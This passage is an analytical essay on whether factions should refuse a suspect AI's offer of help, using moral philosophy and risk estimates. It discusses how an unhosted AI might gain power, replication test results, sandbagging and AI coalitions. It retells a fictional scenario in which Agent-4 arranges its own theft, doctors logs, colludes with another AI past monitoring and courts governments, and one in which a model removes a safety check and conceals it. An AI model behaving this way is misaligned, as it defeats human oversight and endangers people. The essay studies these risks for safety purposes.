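*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that other countries would agree to a ban if they understood the threat. A leader who thinks AI offers a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might gamble, but one who expects certain death has no reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares would back the ban with military force if necessary. Their argument about leaders' incentives is fairly convincing for great powers at peace, whose leaders have a lot to lose. It is less convincing for a regime about to be overrun, whose leaders may expect to die anyway.

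Many people who worry about AI don't share this near-certainty. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, as well as *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The claim that a host's care makes no difference depends on extreme confidence, but the case for refusal doesn't. At a 20% risk per host, refusing still removes 16 percentage points of risk when one rival has accepted.

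### Time, and falling behind

Refusing also gives a faction time to run more tests or build a system it has better reason to trust, without depending on the suspect AI in the meantime. Whether the rest of the world gains time depends on what other factions do, because an AI with other hosts keeps growing stronger, though perhaps more slowly.

After shutting down Agent-4, the fictional United States merges its leading AI companies and spends 20% of the merged company's computing power on keeping Elara-3 aligned and under control, up from the 3% to 9% the companies spent on safety before the merger. By December, about two months after the shutdown, the Americans have narrowly regained the lead and grown confident in Elara-3. The recovery is very quick, and the scenario's author admits that he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

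The knowledge a refuser gains in that time may also help its enemies, and in this case the refuser should welcome that. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent AI, so a state that learned how to align one would have good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

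The main reply is that extra time does little for a faction that has fallen too far behind to use it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that only American leadership offers a realistic way to stop the technology spreading. If so, a faction that refuses the AI's help might finish its careful tests only when an enemy can already dictate terms to it.

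How far a refuser falls behind depends on its lead and its resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and argues that safety measures would cause far less delay than that. *America First*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, asks whether the United States, as the only country that can produce a frontier model, could slow down alone. Both are encouraging for a country with a long lead. But refusing decisive help in a war would set a country back much more than complying with safety rules, and a faction that is losing has no lead to draw on.

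Defeat could also reduce the benefit of refusing, because a victorious rival captures the refuser's computers and weapons and can hand them to the AI. In the two-host example, suppose the rival always wins if it enlists the AI, and the AI is then as dangerous as if both sides had hosted it. The risk after a refusal rises from 15.5% to 27.5%, so refusing lowers the risk by only 4.5 points, the same as under substitution. If the rival has a 40% chance of winning, the reduction is 11.7 points. A faction that expects to lose can preserve some of the reduction by destroying its data centres before the enemy reaches them, as retreating armies have long done with bridges.

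A faction that accepts the AI's help faces the same question about time. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it does to beat rivals to human-level AI and then stand by while they catch up. Aschenbrenner answers that the leader can "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A faction that got ahead by enlisting a suspect AI has a further problem. Its lead comes from the AI, so it can't set the AI aside to make things safer without giving up the lead that was supposed to give it time to do so.

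## Whether the difference one makes is the right test

The test of a refusal so far has been how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Someone could accept every figure in the preceding arguments and still think it wrong to hand power to a suspect AI, just as most people think it wrong to work as a torturer even if someone else would take the job. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, mostly using examples about weapons research, pollution and voting. Whether accepting the AI's help is wrong is a separate question from whether refusing it lowers the risk, and many of their arguments bear on only one.

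### George and Jim

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that he wants him to have the job partly because it will otherwise go to someone with no scruples who will push the research along faster.

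This is the careful-host argument with a laboratory in place of an AI. If George refuses the job, someone worse is certain to take it, so refusing makes the outcome worse. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, George should therefore take the job, and Williams thinks the theory makes this answer obvious. He traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, if George refuses and his replacement develops a worse weapon, George is responsible for it, even though the replacement chose to do the work.

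Williams objects that utilitarianism makes George's opposition to these weapons just one preference among many, which he should drop whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams thinks people can't treat their deepest commitments that way without losing their integrity, because their actions would no longer come from their own convictions. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but he doesn't claim that George's refusal would slow the research.

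In Williams's other, harder example, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty Indians. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one of them, in which case the other nineteen can go free. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but wrong to call this obvious. He still insists that Jim wouldn't be making Pedro shoot by refusing, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

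A faction's leaders are like George because someone wants them to strengthen a thing they distrust on the grounds that a worse person would otherwise do it. They are like Jim because other people would suffer if they refused. Williams remarks that the Indians quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity, and citizens whose country is about to fall would probably feel the same about their president's. But the Indians are begging Jim to accept, and his shot would endanger only people who were already about to die. A faction that enlists a suspect AI endangers people in other countries who have had no say. The argument from integrity seems strongest for individuals, such as an engineer whose superiors order her to connect the AI to the air defences, and weaker for a government deciding for millions.

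A utilitarian might call the engineer's reluctance self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams replies that the utilitarian is only inviting her to see her feelings as utilitarians do, as unpleasant experiences that matter little compared with the lives at stake. To her, those feelings express a belief that the act is wrong, and calling them squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

### A hundred bandits and their beans

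Jonathan Glover took the opposite side in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He started from the weapons scientist's excuse and a similar one people gave for selling British arms to South Africa. He pointed out that there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so the excuse, if it works, would justify almost anything. Yet he thought it was very hard for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, to answer the excuse, and he was broadly sympathetic to consequentialism.

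Some versions of the excuse fail even on consequentialist terms. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of beans. A week later some of them have qualms about a second raid, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates, because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

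Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm it contributes to. If a hundred such acts add up to one noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it. Every bandit has therefore stolen the equivalent of a whole lunch. Glover contrasts this with voting, which has a sharp threshold, so a single vote either changes the result or has no effect on it.

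Factions can end up in a similar position to the bandits. In the earlier table, twelve hosts that each create a 20% risk produce a total risk of about 93%, yet one host's refusal removes only 1.7 percentage points. The twelve marginal risks add up to about 21 points, so more than three-quarters of the total is left out if each host counts only the difference it makes.

Applying Glover's principle would give each faction a twelfth of the total, or 7.8 points. That might be a fair way to assign blame, but it would be a bad estimate of what one refusal would achieve. The bandits' thefts add up exactly, since each missing bean was taken by one particular bandit, while the hosts' risks overlap. AI catastrophe also has a sharp threshold, as an election does, because the AI either takes power or doesn't.

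Glover instead looks at side effects when assessing the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something more useful. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what colleagues think of such research, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive his employers every day, and may become more deceptive in the rest of his life. A faction that enlists an AI it secretly means to restrain could have a similar problem, since it would have to hide its suspicions from the AI and perhaps from its own soldiers.

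Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough, because one can imagine a scientist with a large family to feed who is so obscure that nobody notices what he does. A great power's refusal is much harder to overlook, so side effects should count for more in its case than in a small militia's. Side effects also bear on both questions, because they are real consequences and some of them could lower the risk.

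### When every faction's marginal risk is zero

Harder cases arise when one person's act really does change nothing. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him on its own. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. If either gunman had not fired, the man would still have died, so neither made him worse off. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

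Suppose three factions are at war with one another, and a suspect AI can cause a catastrophe only if at least one of them hosts it. If any do, the chance that it causes one is 30%, no matter how many host it.

| Factions hosting the AI | Risk of catastrophe | Reduction if one of them had refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 30% | 0 points |
| 3 | 30% | 0 points |

If all three factions accept the AI's help, each faction's analysts can correctly report that its own choice adds no risk. Yet together the three have raised the risk from zero to 30%, so on Parfit's principle all three act wrongly.

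The principle needs some limit on who belongs to the group. In Parfit's example, the victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. Parfit therefore defines the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here that group is the three hosts, and it excludes a neutral country that never received an offer. The definition doesn't identify a single group if the AI needs two hosts and gets three, because any two of them could have prevented the catastrophe.

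Parfit later withdrew the principle. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, he wrote that we need to consider only the effects of single acts. When several people cause a harm that would still have happened if any one of them had not acted, they act wrongly together, although each may be doing what is best given what the others do. Blame falls only on individuals and depends on what they had reason to believe.

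Each faction's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. If a faction thinks each of the other two is 90% likely to accept, independently, it has a 1% chance of being the only host, so accepting adds 0.3 percentage points of risk. At 50% each, accepting adds 7.5 points. Parfit concludes that if refusing does no harm, a person should refuse whenever there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, because refusing may make things better. But if refusing alone has a serious downside, such as losing a war, it can make the outcome worse, so it matters a great deal how likely the others are to refuse.

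So a group can do badly without any member making a mistake. Donald Regan examined this problem in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*. People who all successfully follow utilitarianism may still not produce the best result together. For example, two factions that both accept the AI's help may each be doing the best they can given the other's choice, though both would do better if both refused. The 1984 chapter adds that someone who has chosen the best act available to him may still have failed in his duty if he could have persuaded the group to do something better. A faction that accepts because its rivals will accept should therefore at least have asked them not to.

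Parfit's change of mind didn't settle the matter. According to the paper *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Jackson thinks consequentialists don't need to consider sets of acts. Another philosopher, Eggleston, thinks that considering them commits Parfit to the view that merely taking part can matter morally. The paper argues that one can consider sets of acts without accepting that view.

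### Taking part

According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people learn as children to assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Christopher Kutz challenges both conditions in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which so many airmen took part that one more or less would hardly have mattered. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz argues that the airmen are accountable for the firestorm because they intentionally took part in the collective act that caused it.

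Kutz's idea best fits the people inside a faction. The minister who signs the agreement with the AI, the engineer who gives it access and the officer who guards its computers are all working on one project, and each could say that a colleague would otherwise have done the job. The idea fits rival hosts badly, because they have no common aim and are trying to destroy one another. Parfit's 1984 principle still covers rival hosts, because it requires only that their acts together do harm.

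In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to wrongdoing remains wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. They discuss aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide, and doctors who treat patients undergoing torture.

They also distinguish degrees of involvement. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, explains that the lookout and the getaway driver are full partners in a bank robbery, while other people may only contribute to a wrong that isn't their own. How much a contribution counts depends partly on whether the harm could have happened without it. A faction that enlists a suspect AI in the hope that it is trustworthy doesn't share any plan the AI has to take over, so the faction seems closer to a contributor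 than a partner. If other hosts are available to the AI, the faction's contribution isn't essential either. This would make its complicity less serious but wouldn't remove it.

This is more helpful than a flat yes or no to a people facing extermination, because their government could decide that accepting the AI's help is wrong and also that it must accept. Admitting the wrong could have practical value. In his review of the book for *Ethics & International Affairs*, Hugo Slim (2014) writes that Lepora and Goodin hope awareness of complicity will stop organisations from staying in denial until they have crossed a major threshold and can't easily turn back. A government that admits it is doing something dangerous has more reason to decide in advance what would make it cut the AI off.

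Julia Nefsky tries to base a reason to act on the outcome itself. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, without thinking it will make a difference. Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can play a useful part in bringing about an outcome without deciding it. Elsewhere, she writes that such an act can "make progress toward a change in outcome".

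If Nefsky is right, each refusal could be progress towards a world where the AI has too few hosts, even if no single refusal is decisive. This is plausible while other factions are still deciding, but much less so once enough of them have irreversibly accepted, because it is hard to see what a refusal could then help to achieve. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives bad results in some cases, and so may leave us with no reason to help in any case. He adds that even if we do have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies.

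### When refusal would save nobody

The arguments of Williams, of Kutz, and of Lepora and Goodin, like Parfit's principle about sets of acts, concern whether accepting the AI's help is wrong. They don't change the estimate of how much refusing lowers the risk. Nefsky's account of helping doesn't change it either, since by her definition an act can help without making a difference. A minister who agrees with Kutz may refuse for that reason, but shouldn't tell the public that the refusal makes them safer. An analyst who finds that refusing would achieve nothing hasn't yet shown that accepting is permissible.

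But consequentialists have a good reply. Suppose a rival has already given the AI everything it needs, and another host would add nothing to the danger. Refusing would lose the war without changing the chance of catastrophe. Glover discusses a similar case, in which a state in a nuclear stand-off disarms because it would be best if every state did. If it disarms alone, its enemies may annihilate it. He calls this noble, but says that anyone who does it has given up consequentialism. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, Glover holds that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. When refusing would harm millions of civilians and make nobody safer, it is hard to tell a government that it must refuse.

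Even Parfit's principle about sets of acts allows for this. In another of his cases, one man has tricked the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second man can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the victim at once and painlessly. Parfit says the second man should do it and is no accomplice, because he would not have killed if the poisoner hadn't acted first. A faction that enlists the AI only because a rival has already made the danger unavoidable is in much the same position, while one that would have enlisted it anyway is more like the second gunman.

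Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* draws a similar line for governments that defend arms exports by saying that some other country would supply the weapons. A government sells conditionally if it would sell only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference. Likewise, a faction accepts an AI's help conditionally if its leaders would turn the AI down on learning that their rival had done so. A faction that badly wants to win would probably accept even more eagerly, in which case the rival's choice was never its reason for accepting.

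The consequentialist reply also works only if the difference is zero or extremely close to it. Parfit counts ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes. His example is nuclear engineers who disregard any one-in-a-million risk of a disaster, although a reactor has many components and each runs its risk every day. If AI catastrophe killed everyone, even the 0.3 percentage points in the three-faction example would amount to 24 million lives on average. In *Philosophy, et cetera* (2013), a consequentialist argues that people always misdescribe supposed cases of no difference. Either each contribution makes a very small difference, or a few contributions trigger a large one, and the expected result is much the same.

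So a consequentialist can defend accepting the AI's help when refusing really can't prevent catastrophe, but a faction in the middle of a war will rarely know that. Glover also worried that if people came to believe that wrongs which make no difference are permissible, they would use specious arguments to excuse all sorts of terrible things. Experiments can test whether people really do this. Glover considered whether consequentialists should keep the idea to themselves, but a government can't easily keep its reasoning secret, because its officials have to know why they are giving an AI access to their networks, and its rivals will draw their own conclusions from its decision.

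## Whether the AI could succeed without a human ally

How much refusal can reduce risk depends partly on *u*, the risk if nobody hosts the AI. Most of the earlier examples set *u* at 2%, but that number was invented. The real value could be close to zero or nearly as high as the risk with a host, depending on how much the AI needs from people and how much of that they would have to give willingly.

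An AI without a host can still get human help. It could pay a stranger to open a bank account or trick a cloud company into renting it servers. Neither would be a host, because a host is a faction that has accepted the AI's help. So *u* includes everything an AI could get by buying, stealing and lying.

### What a host supplies

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways a misaligned AI might gain power and the obstacles it would meet. The table adapts his list, starting with what a host could give the AI.

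| What a host can give | How an AI might get it alone | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hacking, renting or buying it | High demand, and chip factories that cost billions |
| Physical force | Taking over automated factories, drones and weapons, or paying and threatening people | Much of the world's machinery still needs human workers |
| Access to secure systems | Breaking in | Defences that improve too, perhaps with the help of other AIs |
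| Money | Theft, investment, selling services | A poor starting position, competition and financial monitoring |
| Legal standing | Shell companies, or posing as a person | Identity checks |
| Protection from other humans | Hiding, or spreading copies over many computers | Large projects are hard to hide |

Money and computing power are the easiest to get without a host, because both can be obtained through trade. Protection is much harder to get. A government can put the AI in a large data centre and defend the building with soldiers, but an AI with no host has to stay small enough to hide. Carlsmith points out that scientific research and manufacturing can require a lot of noticeable infrastructure, so a hidden AI might design a new weapon but have no laboratory to build it in.

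Using physical force without a human ally would also be difficult. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is far cleverer than any human but still avoids rash moves, because people have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Its robot economy also depends at first on shipments from the human one. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's later scenario thought AIs could take direct control of resources only once they had enough military power on their side to stop anyone taking those resources back. These remarks are about fiction, but the underlying problem is ordinary logistics, since computers need electricity, spare parts and someone to fit them.

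An AI without a host would probably also be reluctant to kill large numbers of people, because if it released a plague before it had robots to run the power stations, it would soon lose its own computers. But this applies only to an AI that plans ahead and wants to survive, and even that AI might gain a lot through blackmail by threatening to release a plague.

### Strength in numbers

According to a common argument, AIs could overpower humanity even if they were no smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained a human-level system could then run more copies of it than any army has soldiers. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and research how to run themselves more efficiently. People would be right to fear a hostile population of that size and skill even if it could reach them only through the internet.

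I think this is a good argument about an AI that has a host, but a weaker one about an AI that doesn't, because its developer owns the machines that trained it and can switch them off. Explanations of how such an AI would then find a safe base tend to involve human allies who rent servers and buy property for it, or a government that agrees to shelter it. A general refusal would deny it those allies.

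Carlsmith also thinks an AI's bid for power could fail. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best organisations, particularly if they have AI systems on their side. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, and that each one could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. In 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Neither number is an estimate of *u*, since his argument is about systems that people have chosen to deploy.

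Defeating an AI wouldn't necessarily get rid of it, though. Carlsmith says that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. It would also have no "return address", so nobody could deter it by threatening to strike back. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), defence planners have concentrated on human enemies, but a rogue AI could be as great a threat to the United States as a hostile state. Countries have survived hostile states, but they could usually negotiate with them or deter them, and an AI might not respond to either.

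An AI that can't win now may be able to wait. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after people deploy it, until other misaligned systems have caused enough disruption to make a bid for power worthwhile. An AI in hiding could also wait for that disruption, or for a faction desperate enough to host it. Because *u* has to cover the whole period in which the AI might act, it could be high even if the chance of success this year is low.

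### Why an AI might want a host

*AI 2027* describes misaligned AIs that mostly stay in their developer's data centres. A note explains that escape is possible but not the most likely course, because from the AI's point of view the drawbacks, such as people eventually noticing, seem to outweigh the benefits. If it stays, it can use some of the best computers in the world and help design its own successor.

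The same note gives three reasons this could be wrong. The AI might struggle to make its successor share its aims, which would make staying less attractive. Getting caught might also do it little harm, because a company in a race could retrain the copies it still had hastily and badly. And copies outside the data centre could act faster and more aggressively, since they would no longer need human approval.

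In the scenario *AI 2027*, American officials take a similar view of what an escaped AI could do. The safety team finds that the earlier Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but it is unclear how well it would do over the following weeks. Defence officials aren't especially worried about a rogue AI on its own, and the intelligence agencies' main fear is that it would ally with a foreign adversary for protection. *AI 2027* compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned to destroy the capital with a mostly native army.

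If Cortés is a good model, *u* is low and refusal could achieve a lot, provided that rival groups refuse too. But smallpox swept through Tenochtitlan before the final siege, and its spread didn't depend on an alliance. An AI that could make something comparable would depend much less on allies, at least if it didn't mind the consequences for itself.

The AI's offer is also some evidence. A misaligned AI that offers a faction decisive help presumably expects to do better with an ally than without one, so by its own estimate *a* is higher than *u*. The faction can't tell how much higher. It shouldn't ask the AI, which has an incentive to claim that it will succeed regardless and that the faction might as well join the winning side.

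### Alliances between AIs

An AI that no faction would host might turn to other AIs. Governments and companies may be running many of them by then, and some may also be misaligned. If those AIs cooperated with it, it would have allies inside networks that people had kept it out of, and a human refusal would matter much less.

Carlsmith thinks copies of the same system might coordinate much better than groups of people do. It is harder to say whether AIs with different aims would cooperate, and AI safety researchers have argued about it.

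Skeptics ask why a misaligned AI would side with other misaligned AIs rather than with some group of humans, since the other AIs' aims conflict with its own too. Any member of a conspiracy could expose the rest, and people can offer a reward for doing so, backed by courts and contracts. AIs planning to seize power would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have little reason to believe each other's promises, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. The reward might not have to be large, because an AI with modest wants could be satisfied with a small share of the world's resources, and only a few people would have to agree to provide it.

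Others expect the AIs to combine, because they would probably find ways to communicate and could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. On this view, humans are like a tribal leader who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other, while the powers talk constantly, find out what he has offered and divide his land between them. Very capable AIs might also reach agreements that humans couldn't join, by reading one another's code or jointly building a successor that pursued a mixture of their aims. If one AI accused another of plotting, people might be unable to tell which was lying. People might also never make the AIs a generous offer, even if it would work.

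Colonial history doesn't settle this. European powers repeatedly fought each other, and native peoples allied with different sides, but few of those peoples ended up better off. The doubters concede that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals with one another, while humans might well not be. That seems right to me. The case for humans bargaining is strongest with AIs that aren't yet far beyond human ability, so a government would have to be ready to bargain at that stage.

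Coalitions probably raise *u* less than they raise the risk from AIs that already have hosts. An AI on a few stolen servers can offer other AIs little in return for their help. Even the fictional Agent-4, which has hosts, gets only the smaller share of its bargain with China's leading model. But the more that factions rely on misaligned AIs of their own, the more potential partners an AI without a host will have. An AI that brings an offer to a human faction has shown it is willing to deal with humans, so the faction could refuse to host it but keep talking to it.

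### What tests and incidents show

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI could escape human control only if it could hide its behaviour from overseers, plan and act by itself in complex environments, and evade attempts to bring it back under control.

There is little good evidence about whether an AI could succeed without a human ally. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. One was autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers without help. Only two studies covered it, and their findings conflicted, so the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence but it has serious weaknesses,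 not that the risk is small. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers suspect that no responsible experiment could do well on this for the most dangerous properties.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested replication skills one at a time. Its tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought them unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

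AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. This fits the table of what a host supplies.

A 60% average on separate tasks also overstates how often an AI would complete the whole sequence. An AI with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, unless the failure exposed it. AISI says even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without prompting. An AI might also score badly on purpose, which AISI calls sandbagging, so a suspect AI's poor results shouldn't be very reassuring.

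When AISI published these results, it said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A later paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), claims that models can now copy themselves to other computers on their own. Copying itself in an experiment is still easier for a model than staying on those computers while their owners and the police try to remove it.

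The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a real attack rather than an experiment on replication, makes it harder to assume that an AI will do nothing until a faction invites it. But the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. They didn't have to defeat anyone or survive after their developer had turned against them.

The incident is more worrying as an example of an unwitting host. OpenAI had given the agents most of what the table lists, and it was slow to realise that they were behind the attack. An AI that can use an organisation's resources without the leaders' knowledge doesn't need them to accept an offer. For a faction, *u* may depend as much on how well AI companies monitor their own systems as on what an AI could do from a few rented servers.

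Even if an AI survived without a human ally, the harm might fall well short of catastrophe. AISI has described the possible effects of a self-replicating AI as ranging from a nuisance, like an especially malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Neither would be an AI catastrophe as defined here.

### Why an estimate goes out of date

Suppose an AI without a host has to survive, then gather large resources, then defeat the people who oppose it. If its chances at those steps are 40%, 20% and 25%, its overall chance of success, *u*, is 2%. For a more capable AI with twice the chance at each step, *u* is 16%. Moderate improvements in several abilities can therefore turn a small risk into a large one.

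The relevant abilities are improving quickly. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. In 2025, it tested models on a simulated attack with nine stages. They increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages, but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations in full. The 2025 and 2026 simulations may have differed, so the comparison is inexact, but a faction that relied on the 2025 results would have underestimated the newer models.

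*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI agents can do alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows about eightfold in a year, and AISI's replication results from summer 2025 are already more than a year old. Uuk and colleagues note that their review covers systems available only up to mid-2025, and warn that studies of this kind may always lag behind the newest models.

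Carlsmith expects much more infrastructure to be automated by the time AIs are capable enough to seek power, which would give them more to take over without human help. But he also expects better defences, some of them run by AI, which could make a particular AI less dangerous as it ages. An AI in hiding that lacks the resources to train a better version of itself would have to contend with newer systems working against it. So *u* is likely to rise with each new generation of AI, but it may fall for an old one that everybody has refused.

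A higher *u* doesn't always make refusal less useful, because *a* may rise too. In the report's first worked example, with a 25% chance that someone else enlists the AI, refusing lowered the risk by 13.5 percentage points. If *u* rises from 2% to 16% and *a* stays at 20%, the reduction shrinks to 3 points. But if *a* also rises to 50%, because the more capable AI is more dangerous with a host too, refusing lowers the risk by 25.5 points. A faction that notices only that AIs are becoming more independent could wrongly conclude that refusing no longer matters.

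Eventually an AI might be able to defeat everyone from a few rented computers. It would then be about as dangerous without a host as with one, and refusing it would achieve almost nothing. But it would also not need the faction, so it would have little reason to keep any promise it made in return for being let in. No published test shows that an AI can defeat everyone this way today. A faction that receives an offer would need to test that AI, or the most similar one it can find, because last year's results could be far off.

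## Whether a rival or third party would enlist the AI instead

An AI that can't win alone has good reason to approach another party after a faction turns it down. But anyone who says "if we don't take it, they will" is assuming that *s*, the chance that another party enlists the AI, is close to 100%, and it is hard to be that confident about an enemy's decisions in the middle of a war.

Another party can enlist the AI only if it knows the AI is available, can obtain and run it, wants its help, and isn't stopped. The table gives made-up probabilities for three possible hosts. Each probability is conditional on the party having overcome the obstacles in the columns to the left.

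| Possible host | Knows of the AI | Can obtain and run it | Wants it | Nobody stops it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy great power | 95% | 95% | 40% | 95% | 34% |
| Small state losing a war | 90% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Criminal group | 70% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 6% |

The great power could easily get the AI but has a decent model of its own and is wary of an unfamiliar one. The small state is desperate but has few computers. The overall chance in each row is lower than any single figure in that row, so a planner who notes only that the enemy could get past each obstacle will overestimate *s*. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one enlists the AI is about 47%.

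The chance that at least one candidate would enlist the AI rises quickly with the number of candidates. For twenty small states like the one in the table, it would be about 96% if their chances were independent. They aren't, because some obstacles are common to all of them. If the AI never gets out of a sealed data centre, for example, none of the twenty can run it. A faction that is sure whether its enemy would enlist the AI can therefore easily be wrong about whether anyone would, and vice versa.

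### Agent-4 goes looking for hosts

Steven Veld's scenario about Agent-4, which the AI Futures Project published on 11 January 2026, follows an AI as it looks for another party to enlist it. Agent-4's developer, OpenBrain, has two domestic competitors only a month behind it, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. In mid-2027 a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make the system faster. Four intensive-care patients die of overdoses, and the model's logs show that it knew of the danger and told nobody. Congress then requires the companies to hand over their models for government testing, so the government already has some experience of treating AI with suspicion when OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect Agent-4 in September.

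Agent-4 expects to be caught. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it because the theft gives it computers, an alibi and a possible ally. The hackers don't know they had inside help. At DeepCent, an AI called Deep-1 already does most of the work and is secretly misaligned too. Its managers give it the stolen copy to study. Deep-1 slips past their monitoring, talks to Agent-4, and agrees to a kind of corporate merger in which each AI depends on the other and so can't safely betray it.

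In October the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for a week. Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it emphasises anything odd in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human scientists can't conclude much from the results. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. Chinese experts study the American report with Deep-1's help, and Deep-1 nudges them towards the view that Washington shut down Agent-4 because it wouldn't serve American ambitions. The experts still worry about sabotage, so DeepCent freezes Deep-1.

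Both governments could refuse because only they had another model good enough to use instead. The United States had Elara-3 and the legal power to move most of OpenBrain's computers to Elaris. China gave up even less, because its own model, which DeepCent renamed Deep-2, had learned so much from Agent-4 that it was nearly as capable. Deep-2 was also still Agent-4's partner, so China's refusal was close to an acceptance, though nobody in Beijing knew it.

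Most other countries have no such alternative, and Agent-4 is counting on that when it makes them its offer in November. It tells receptive leaders that it can also help them personally and politically. It creates some of the demand for its help by making hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates far more effective. Some governments then use it in policing and cyberdefence, and crime in their countries falls sharply.

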